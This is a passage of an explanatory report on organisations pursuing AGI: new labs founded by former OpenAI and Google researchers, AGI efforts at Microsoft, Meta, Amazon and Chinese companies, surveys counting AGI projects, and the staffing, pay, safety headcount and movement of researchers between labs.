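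The company's legal form adds only a little. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance profit against its public purpose. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said it has wide leeway to decide how to measure that benefit. The form mainly lets directors put the mission first. For example, they could refuse a very high offer from a buyer they considered dangerous, which the directors of an ordinary company might have to accept. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not the people the purpose is meant to help.

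### xAI and its absorption into SpaceX

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. He registered xAI in Nevada the same month. By then he regarded OpenAI as a profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence, and he accused it of training its chatbot to be politically correct.

Musk announced the lab in July, with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". He also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that an AI that was as curious as possible would want to keep humanity alive because people are much more interesting than a lifeless planet. This is a weak guarantee, since a biologist can be fascinated by mice and still dissect them, and a curious AI might learn enough by keeping a few people under observation. The plan also doesn't explain how to train a system to care about the truth.

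xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form that Anthropic uses. It had dropped that status by May 2024, around the time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. CNBC reported the change in 2025, citing state records.

In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Musk argued for the second deal by saying that AI would soon need more electricity than companies could easily supply on Earth, and that SpaceX could launch solar-powered data centres into orbit. xAI was also spending far more than it earned, and the deal gave it a richer parent company. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public that June. OpenAI's other founders had refused to let Musk attach it to Tesla in 2018, but he faced no such opposition at xAI. xAI's research now has to compete with rockets and satellites for SpaceX's money.

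### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to dismiss Altman and then changed his mind. The next month he, Gross and Levy founded Safe Superintelligence. They promised that the company would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and would sell nothing until it had built one. They wanted to protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure.

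Safe Superintelligence's plan is almost the opposite of Anthropic's, although both sets of founders left OpenAI and both put safety first. Anthropic sells products to fund its research and gain influence. Safe Superintelligence has no customers to satisfy, but it depends on patient investors and cannot learn from how the public uses its systems. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. He also said that making models bigger would no longer be enough and that the field needed new ideas.

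Murati resigned as OpenAI's chief technology officer in September 2024, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. Five months later she announced Thinking Machines Lab, with several other former OpenAI researchers. They complained that knowledge of the most advanced systems was concentrated in a few labs and that users could not easily adapt those systems to their own needs. Their first product, Tinker, lets researchers and companies train openly available models on their own data without managing the computers. This gives them more control over how a model behaves than users of a finished chatbot have.

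### Founders who want new methods

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, set up Meta's AI research lab in 2013. He had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, because text contains too little of what people learn by seeing and acting. Meta focused increasingly on language models, and in November 2025 he announced he was leaving to start what became AMI Labs.

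LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict the consequences of actions. In his approach, a network first turns a scene into a simpler internal description and then predicts how that description will change. If someone pushes a glass off a table, for example, the network would predict that the glass will fall and break. It would not try to predict every pixel of the next few seconds of video, because no program could get the position of every splinter right. A system with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. A robot could then work out that it should catch the glass, without having to learn this by breaking hundreds of them.

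Silver, who had worked on both DQN and AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind because he thinks AI relies too heavily on human data. A system that learns by imitating people may struggle to go beyond what people know, whereas AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go only by playing against itself and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had studied human games. At Ineffable Intelligence, he wants to build systems that learn this way in many fields. The difficulty, as with AlphaGo's successors, is that few fields have a result as quick and clear as a win at Go.

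Tokenfeed reports a more radical view from Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. He had concluded that fundamental research was no longer possible there. At his company, Core Automation, he wants to replace both reinforcement learning and pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text.

These founders may be right that existing methods have limits, but their labs have yet to show that the alternatives work better. Language models have also kept improving rapidly since LeCun and Silver left their jobs. The large labs already use reinforcement learning to train their models, so Silver's disagreement is partly about how much human data to start with. LeCun is taking a bigger risk, because he thinks predicting text is the wrong foundation.

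Dean's company is more an attempt to use current methods faster than a rejection of them. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had all worked at Google. They want AI to propose experiments, run them and evaluate the results without a person involved at each stage, according to *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026). The company does not have to build AGI to succeed at this, but machine learning is one of the fields it wants to automate, so its systems could help design more capable successors.

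### Did each lab begin in distrust of the last?

Distrust partly explains the early splits between these labs. OpenAI's founders did not want Google to control AGI, Amodei did not trust OpenAI's leaders, and Musk thought OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. But Musk had also tried to take control of OpenAI before he left, and Amodei had fought for more authority. People often tell the labs' whole history as one of distrust, with each group of founders breaking away from the one before. That account is useful to Anthropic, whose staff privately call their brand strategy the "healthy alternative", according to To Vima.

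The two labs that came out of OpenAI after its 2023 crisis were founded for a mix of reasons. Sutskever and Murati had both raised concerns about Altman, so distrust of him probably made it easier for them to leave. But Sutskever said he was leaving to do research without products, and Murati said she wanted to explore on her own. Two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026, which suggests that they, at least, had no lasting objection to the company.

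The newest labs mostly don't fit this pattern. LeCun and Silver left over how to build intelligent machines, and Tworek left because he could no longer do the research he wanted. Google was a founding investor in Discovery Loop and agreed to supply its computing for the first year, which suggests that Dean did not leave in anger. Nolan reports that Dean told the New York Times that a team outside a public company could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean was expressing a reservation about public companies rather than accusing his colleagues, although founders who need their former employer's money have a reason to avoid criticising it.

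Money also made it easier to leave. DeepMind started with £2 million, whereas Silver raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence before it had a product. A well-known researcher who disagrees even mildly with an employer can now raise enough money to start a lab and try another approach.

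## Which large technology companies and Chinese labs are pursuing AGI, and how many projects are there?

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have a unit that aims at general or superhuman AI, and at least five Chinese companies have named AGI as a goal. Most of these companies adopted the goal after 2020, when the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, found 72 AGI projects around the world. Most of the 72 were very small, and the list left out several companies that are now important. The number of projects depends on whether one counts organisations that say they want AGI or those that can train the most capable models.

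### Microsoft

For years Microsoft helped fund OpenAI's pursuit of AGI but could not pursue it alone. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that its deal with OpenAI barred it from AGI research and limited how much computing it could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI, called this "a big limitation" for a company of that size. A new agreement on 28 October 2025 allowed Microsoft to "independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", according to OpenAI (2025), and Microsoft kept a stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI. The agreement still capped the computing for any AGI model that Microsoft built with OpenAI's intellectual property, but the cap was far above what the leading models of the day had needed.

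Nine days later Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team. In its founding statement, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promised advanced AI that would "always work for, in service of, people and humanity". He rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" and wrote that nobody he had met could say how to keep a constantly improving superintelligence safe. He therefore proposed building more limited systems that have restricted autonomy and "tend towards the domain specific". His main example was medical diagnosis. He reported that a Microsoft system solved 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while human doctors solved about 20% at best.

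A system that diagnoses diseases better than any doctor but does nothing else is narrow AI. If Microsoft built only such systems, its "superintelligence team" would not be pursuing AGI in Legg's sense. Goldman and Kahn thought the industry's use of "superintelligence" was "better marketing than science" for now.

Suleyman led the team at first. In 2026 Microsoft reorganised the group behind its Copilot assistant so that he could put "all my energy" into superintelligence, according to his message quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft’s Copilot leadership shake‑up signals a major shift*. Microsoft also hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under him, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. By August Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reports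 that he described its long-term mission as "self-sufficiency", the business aim of ending Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's models.

In October 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training a large general model, MAI-Base-2, which took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, divided among many sub-networks called experts. It uses only a few experts for each piece of text, so about 3% of the parameters are active at any moment. This makes a very large model much cheaper to train and run.

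Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing to train, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). He relied partly on private technical information about OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot easily check the comparison. He also said the model needed only a twelfth of the computing of a similar model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Microsoft's published measurements show a 4.2- to 12.3-fold reduction, depending on the test, so he chose the end of the range most favourable to Microsoft.

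A month later he was more cautious. OpenAI had proposed that labs compare models by how well they predict text, using a score on which lower is better. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman placed "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. That was better than GPT-4's score of about 0.91 but slightly behind OpenAI's newest models, which scored below 0.8.

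Microsoft AI mostly sells specialised models. In November it released seven, including ones for writing software, making images and finding security flaws. Its announcement, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), advertises the main coding model as reaching 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. It gives the unit's mission as building "the very best models in the world" for developers and businesses. This is a more ordinary ambition than the one Suleyman set out a year earlier, though a company would not explain its philosophy in a product launch.

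### Meta and Amazon

Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence. In June 2025 he reorganised the company's AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired Alexandr Wang to lead it. Wang had founded Scale AI, which prepares training data for other labs, and Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of that company. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became chief scientist.

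In a public letter that July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone", meaning an assistant that knows its user well and helps with whatever that person wants to do. He contrasted this with rivals who, he thought, wanted a central system to automate all valuable work. The difference may be smaller than he suggested, because an assistant good enough to help anyone with anything could also do most people's jobs. The plan also suits Meta, which earns its money from personal apps. By August 2026, Meta's best model ranked above Google's best released model, according to Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis.

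Amazon put AGI in a team's name before either of them did. In 2023 it asked Rohit Prasad, who had run the science behind its voice assistant Alexa, to lead a group working on AGI. In December 2024 it opened a separate AGI lab in San Francisco under David Luan, a former OpenAI research leader, to develop agents that can carry out tasks on a computer and eventually in the physical world. Luan has described AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they want on a computer. This is less demanding than Legg's definition, since a person would still direct and correct the work.

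Prasad left at the end of 2025. Amazon then combined the AGI group with its chip design and quantum computing teams under Peter DeSantis, a longtime executive from its cloud business, and put the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel in charge of its most advanced model research. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so, like Microsoft, it can profit from AGI even if another company builds it.

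### Five Chinese labs

DeepSeek is the Chinese lab most closely identified with AGI. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 after making his money running a hedge fund that trades by computer. He said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that its main obstacle was American restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, not money. The fund paid for the research, so DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy and little need for a product. DeepMind in its early years also did research without an obvious product, though it depended on outside investors. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public model from a few months earlier, and let anyone download it.

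Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was also founded in 2023. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. He set the company three milestones on the way to AGI: models that can take in very long texts, models that understand images and other media as well as words, and a general design that keeps improving without human input. A system that improves itself in this way might exceed human ability.

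Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019 to make machines think as people do. The company now uses the name Z.ai abroad, and it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

The other two labs belong to much larger companies. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the main objective of its AI strategy. That September he said that AGI was certain to arrive and was only a step towards superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and customers will need a lot more of it if he is right, so he had a commercial reason to sound confident. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, set up a research team called Seed in 2023. In early 2025 it added a longer-term AGI research programme, whose researchers were supposed to be free from the pressure of quarterly targets.

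These companies are close to the leaders, though the gap is hard to express as a single figure. In Hill-Smith's ranking, one or two Chinese labs were also ahead of Google. According to Le Monde Informatique, Microsoft reported that MAI-Base-2 beat base models from DeepSeek, Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and the phone maker Xiaomi on tests it had kept out of its training data. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft was testing its own product and base models are only the starting point for the finished systems that people use. But Microsoft's choice of Chinese models as the public standard to beat is revealing. Chinese labs let others download many of their best models, so anyone can test them directly, whereas the leading American labs mostly do not offer downloads.

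### Does China's government share the goal?

American officials often speak of a race with China to build AGI. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a government AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission assumed that Beijing also wanted to build AGI.

There is some evidence for that. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. The city of Beijing supports a research institute devoted to general AI, and Xi Jinping met Liang and other business leaders in February 2025.

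Those who doubt that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI point to the details of its policies. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aims to get factories, hospitals, schools and public offices to use AI, with targets for how widely they should adopt it. None of this requires a system as capable as a person. The government's 2017 strategy for leading the world in AI also appears to have meant mainly narrow AI, according to *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020).

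They looked for government AGI projects worldwide and found only two that were wholly within a state. Both were academic projects at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, though both had worked with China's military medical academy. They found no sign that any government was pursuing AGI for major strategic advantage. This finding is old, and because they searched mainly in English and could not see secret programmes, they could have missed the projects that matter most.

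Chinese AI founders and their government may want different things. Liang can pursue AGI while officials value DeepSeek for making Chinese industry more productive and less reliant on American technology. The labs would still have state support, and officials could change their priorities quickly if they saw a lab getting close to AGI. But state support for these reasons is weak evidence that China already has its own Manhattan Project for AGI.

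### What the surveys found

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) was the first attempt to list every active AGI project and describe who ran it and why. Baum found 45 projects using academic papers, conference proceedings, project websites and internet searches. For the 2020 edition, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 72 projects.

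The number of projects barely changed between 2017 and 2020, rising from 70 to 72 as 13 stopped and 15 started. The original count for 2017 was 45, but the new searches also found projects that had already existed that year, so comparing the 2020 total with the original count would wrongly suggest 60% growth. The table gives all three sets of figures, using the 2020 rules for sorting projects into categories.

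| | Found in 2017 | Active in 2017, as known in 2020 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| At private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| At companies with public shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| At universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Small (about 5 full-time staff or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Large (about 50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stated aim of benefiting humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
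| Stated aim of advancing knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on AGI safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| No identifiable position on safety | 26 | 39 | 38 |

Some projects had more than one aim or belonged to more than one type of institution. A few were based at non-profits or in governments, or had no institution. The real changes between 2017 and 2020 were a fall in university projects and a rise in projects at private companies. Several professors had retired or moved to other work.

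The United States led 32 of the 72 projects in 2020. China led five, Britain four, and Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland three each. American organisations also took part in six of the nine projects with a Chinese presence, so Fitzgerald and colleagues saw more cooperation than competition between the two countries.

The four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The smallest were run by people working alone in their spare time. About three quarters of the projects had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer.

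The projects' stated aims are not always a good guide to their motives. Only three gave making money as a goal, although 45 were at companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only explicit statements and warn that many of the others probably wanted profit too. Companies have good reasons to tell the public that their AI will cure diseases and to reserve financial forecasts for investors.

Only 18 of the 72 projects did safety work of their own or supported it elsewhere. Another 12 acknowledged the problem without a dedicated effort, and four dismissed it. The researchers found no public position for the other 38. They criticise universities in particular, but the difference in their figures is modest. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45%) took some interest in safety, compared with five of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). One more academic project would have closed the gap. The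 survey also could not measure the quality of the work, so a thoughtful page on a start-up's website could count as much as a team of researchers at DeepMind.

### Why the list missed important companies

The 2020 list included projects that had been active in the previous three years and either said they were trying to build AGI or were doing research towards something that people regard as AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded another 39 projects that used the term but did little visible work on it, and suspected that some of them only wanted to attract attention.

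The most important rule excluded projects that worked only on deep learning, unless they said they were aiming at AGI. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, and it underlies all of today's language models. The researchers left these projects out partly because thousands of groups used deep learning and would have outnumbered all the others, and partly because many experts doubted that it could lead to AGI. As a result, the rule could exclude a large company that had thousands of chips but no interest in the term AGI, even though a hobbyist with a theory of the mind could qualify.

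| Company or lab | In the 2020 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | Narrow AI | Its 2017 transformer became the basis of language models, and it merged with DeepMind in 2023 |
| Amazon | Searched, no AGI project found | Had an AGI team by 2023 |
| Alibaba | Searched, no AGI project found | Named AGI as its main AI objective in 2025 |
| Microsoft | An AGI project at Microsoft Research | Later agreed, or had already agreed, to leave AGI to OpenAI until October 2025 |
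| Facebook, now Meta | An AGI project called CommAI | Formed Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 |
| Uber | An AGI project, Uber AI Labs | Closed the lab in May 2020 |

The survey's clearest failure is its classification of Google Brain. OpenAI had already used Brain's transformer to build GPT-3, yet the survey put Brain in the same category as groups working on narrow tools. That category accurately described Brain's stated aims, but a survey of aims could not show that a design for translating sentences would matter more to AGI than most of the projects with AGI in their name.

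None of the five Chinese labs was on the list of 72. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet, but Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance did. The five projects led from China included groups at Baidu and Tencent, the country's other big technology companies, and one programmer's project on GitHub. Baum had noted in his summary of the 2017 survey that China's projects were all small but that some belonged to organisations able to expand them quickly. That observation was a better guide to later developments than the number of projects.

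The same method would have the opposite problem now, because saying you want AGI has become normal. In the 2000s the term could damage a researcher's reputation, so people who used it usually meant it. Now it helps companies attract investors and staff, and a team that makes cheap coding tools can have "superintelligence" in its name. A new list based on stated aims would probably include many more than 72 projects and be a poorer guide to who might succeed.

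### Who can train a frontier model?

An alternative is to count organisations by what they can build, regardless of their aims. A reasonable criterion is that an organisation has trained its own general-purpose model from scratch, and that a finished version ranks at or near the top in independent tests. This excludes companies that adapt someone else's model and labs that have an ambitious goal but have released nothing.

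By that standard, Hill-Smith's ranking gives six or seven such organisations in August 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta, one or two Chinese labs, and Google, which was close enough behind to count. Microsoft is the hardest to classify. Its base model seems to be near the frontier, but the evidence comes mainly from Microsoft, and a good base model needs a lot more training before it can do useful work. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence would be near the top of any list based on aims, but it does not qualify here because it has no public model to test. The criterion also does not cover models that labs keep to themselves, and a ranking can change within weeks.

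Regulators often prefer to set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training, which a company can report before anyone tests the model. But how capable a model a company gets from that computing depends on how efficiently it uses its chips. If Suleyman was right that Microsoft matched OpenAI's base model with a quarter of the computing, a threshold set at half of what OpenAI used would cover OpenAI's model but not Microsoft's, although the two were about equally good. As methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models.

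The choice of criterion matters because people count AGI projects partly to judge how dangerous a race between them might be. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a mathematical model of such a race, in which the danger rises with the number of competitors, how strongly each wants to win, and how similar their abilities are. A lab two years ahead can spend six months testing a system and still finish first, but a lab one month ahead cannot. On this reasoning, most of the 72 projects of 2020 added little to the danger because they had no realistic chance of catching DeepMind or OpenAI, and six or seven labs with nearly equal models are more dangerous despite being far fewer.

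## Who works at these organisations?

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, almost 18 times as many as in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ thousands of people, while DeepSeek built a model close to the frontier with fewer than 200. These totals usually include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers, and the labs rarely say how many of their staff work on safety. Well-known researchers often move between labs, taking what they know with them. Employees have also tried to influence how their companies develop AI, with mixed results.

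### How many people work there

| Organisation | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source of the latest figure | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 (September 2026) | 300 (2023) | Filing with the US financial regulator | All employees |
| OpenAI | About 4,500 (March 2026) | 770 (2023) | Press report | All employees |
| Google DeepMind | 4,013 (2026) | 3,008 (2025) | Public career profiles | Anyone whose profile names DeepMind as their employer |
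| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Just under 3,000 (October 2025) | About 600 more before job cuts that month | Press report | Research, product and infrastructure staff |
| xAI | About 1,000 (September 2025) | About 1,500 before job cuts that month | Press report | Only the people who label and write training data |
| DeepSeek | About 160 (early 2025) | Not known | Press reports | All employees |
| Safe Superintelligence | About 20 (early 2025) | 10 (September 2024) | Press reports | All employees |

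Anthropic's latest figure is the most reliable because it comes from the company's S-1, and a company can face lawsuits over false statements in such a filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports the figure. For 2023, The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 within the year and OpenAI from 375 to 770. The Financial Times reported OpenAI's more recent figure in March 2026, along with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

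It is hard to tell how many people work at Google DeepMind. Its British company files accounts every year, including DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. But according to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, the accounts for 2019 to 2024 do not give the number of employees, because other Alphabet companies employ the staff and charge DeepMind for them. That charge was £1.01 billion in 2024.

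Outsiders therefore count people's online career profiles. The figure of 4,013 comes from Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?*, which gives the rise since 2025 as 2.5%, although the rise between its own two figures is 33%. TrueUp, a website that tracks technology jobs, lists 7,000 employees without explaining how it got the number. A profile count can miss people who list their employer as Google, and it can include people who left and never updated their profile. DeepMind probably has between 4,000 and 7,000 staff, but these sources are not enough to give a narrower range.

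The totals also combine very different jobs. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a marketing chief and the head of Google Cloud's partner programmes alongside a prominent researcher from Meta's superintelligence group. xAI's largest team in 2025 was its data annotators, who write and grade examples used to train its models. Business Insider reported that the company dismissed about 500 of them that September, a drop in headcount that tells us very little about how many researchers xAI had.

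### Pay

Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports from company accounts that OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff, mostly in salaries and share awards. The £2.3 million average probably overstates what a typical employee earned, because a few very large share awards can raise it. The value of share awards in the accounts is also an estimate, and their eventual worth depends on the company's success. For OpenAI as a whole, The Wall Street Journal reported share awards averaging about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

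Revelio Labs puts the average DeepMind salary at only about $178,000. The gap is smaller than it looks because salary excludes shares, which make up much of the pay at these companies.

The biggest offers go to a small number of people. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior hires could expect so much. According to Fortune (2026), labs compete for staff because relatively few people have experience of training and improving frontier models. Labs can't easily increase that number, because people can only get the experience by working on training runs, which are very expensive.

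### Where the researchers come from

Many researchers at American labs grew up abroad. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, published by the think tank MacroPolo in 2024, covered researchers with papers accepted at a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The place of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and the sample included researchers at universities as well as companies. The New York Times reported that all 11 researchers Zuckerberg named when he announced Meta's superintelligence group were immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

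DeepSeek draws on a different pool of researchers. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025) traced the careers of about 200 contributors to its papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever studied or worked at an American institution. So DeepSeek did not depend mainly on people returning from American labs.

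DeepMind began in London, but Revelio Labs finds that 56% of its staff now work in North America. The 2023 merger with Google Brain, an American group, probably accounts for much of this.

### How many work on safety

The labs seldom publish the share of their staff who work on safety, and any figure would depend on how they defined safety work. The definition might cover only research on keeping very capable systems under human control, or it might also include blocking spam accounts, filtering abusive content and protecting the company's computers.

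The numbers have been small on the narrow definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in comments to Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained. OpenAI has grown a great deal since. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. Anthropic's total staff is now almost nine times as large as that worldwide group.

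The numbers are small partly because too few people have the right training. The labs' priorities are another reason, since a lab willing to pay millions for a researcher who can improve its next model could pay as much for one who can test it.

### Moves between the labs

Noam Shazeer's career shows how much one researcher can be worth to these companies. He joined Google in 2000, after leaving a graduate course, and was one of the transformer's eight inventors. According to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), he left in 2021, frustrated by Google's slow approvals, after failing to get permission to release a chatbot called Meena. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of his start-up, Character.AI, and bring him back, and he became one of the leaders of Gemini.

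On 18 June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was moving to OpenAI to lead research on model architecture, the basic design of the networks. Altman replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had "most wanted to work with since the very beginning of OpenAI", according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026). Huxiu again blames Google's bureaucracy, saying that new features needed reviews by several departments. This fits Shazeer's reasons for leaving in 2021, but this time he said only that the decision had been difficult.

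A day later John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Hassabis had put him in charge of the AlphaFold team only months after Jumper finished his doctorate. Jumper gave no reason for leaving, and Anthropic did not announce what he would do. His new work could be in biology, where Anthropic has been investing, or in coding. *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将* (听雨, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he had recently been a core member of Google's effort to improve AI coding, in which Anthropic was ahead.

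Two well-known people left Google DeepMind within two days, and its leadership changed within weeks. Fortune reports figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical careers, showing that DeepMind hired about 12 research and advanced engineering staff for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two for each one who left, so it was still gaining these staff overall, but more slowly relative to departures.

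Even that fall does not prove that more people were leaving, because slower hiring also lowers the ratio. If ten people leave in each of two quarters, and the lab hires 120 in the first and 20 in the second, the ratio drops from 12 to 2. The starting point may also be misleading, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in the second quarter of 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals, the ratio for that quarter would have been unusually high.

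The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Part of the imbalance arose because Anthropic was by far the smallest of the three and growing fast, so it had few people to lose and many jobs to fill. But its retention rate was also the highest of the four, which suggests that people liked working there. The figures predate the moves of 2026 and Anthropic's listing, which made it easier for staff to sell their shares and leave.

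### What happens to secrets

Researchers who change jobs are not allowed to take documents or code, but they remember what worked. Knowing what failed is just as useful. If a lab has spent three months and millions of dollars finding out that a promising training method stops working in large models, a researcher who leaves for a rival can save it from repeating the experiment.

California law does little to slow the movement of staff between labs. Most of the American labs have their headquarters there, and the state's courts do not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. British law gives employees less freedom to move. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had kept some departing staff in London on full pay for up to a year on condition that they did not work for a rival. Much of what they knew would have been out of date after a year. Companies can still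 sue over stolen trade secrets, but xAI's failed case against OpenAI suggests that it is hard to prove that a rival encouraged the theft.

Researchers' moves between labs help to explain why six or seven labs have models of similar quality. They also make it harder for a careful lab to build a long lead and use it for testing. But researchers take ideas about safety with them too, and someone who has learned to test models for dangerous abilities can set up similar tests at the next company.

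Methods also spread without hiring. DeepSeek, whose team had mostly never worked in the United States, released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI first showed one. It could learn from published research and from using its rivals' products. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could be trained to reason at length, other labs knew the idea was worth pursuing.

### Employees as a check on their companies

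Staff can put pressure on a lab because it needs them. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that many employees joined because of its safety mission, and that some may leave if they feel it is not living up to its values. The clearest case of staff pressure is the 2023 revolt that brought Altman back to OpenAI. But that revolt protected a chief executive from his own board, so employees don't always use their power in favour of caution.

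In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Even if all the signatories had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which together employ roughly 14,000 people, they would have made up only about 8% of those companies' staff.

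The employees wrote to the government rather than to their own managers, which makes sense if they thought that no lab would slow down alone, as Mowshowitz later concluded about Anthropic. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). The letter may have made that easier for them, but a chief executive risks very little by supporting a slowdown that depends on everyone else, and the letter can't be given much credit without evidence that they would otherwise have stayed silent.

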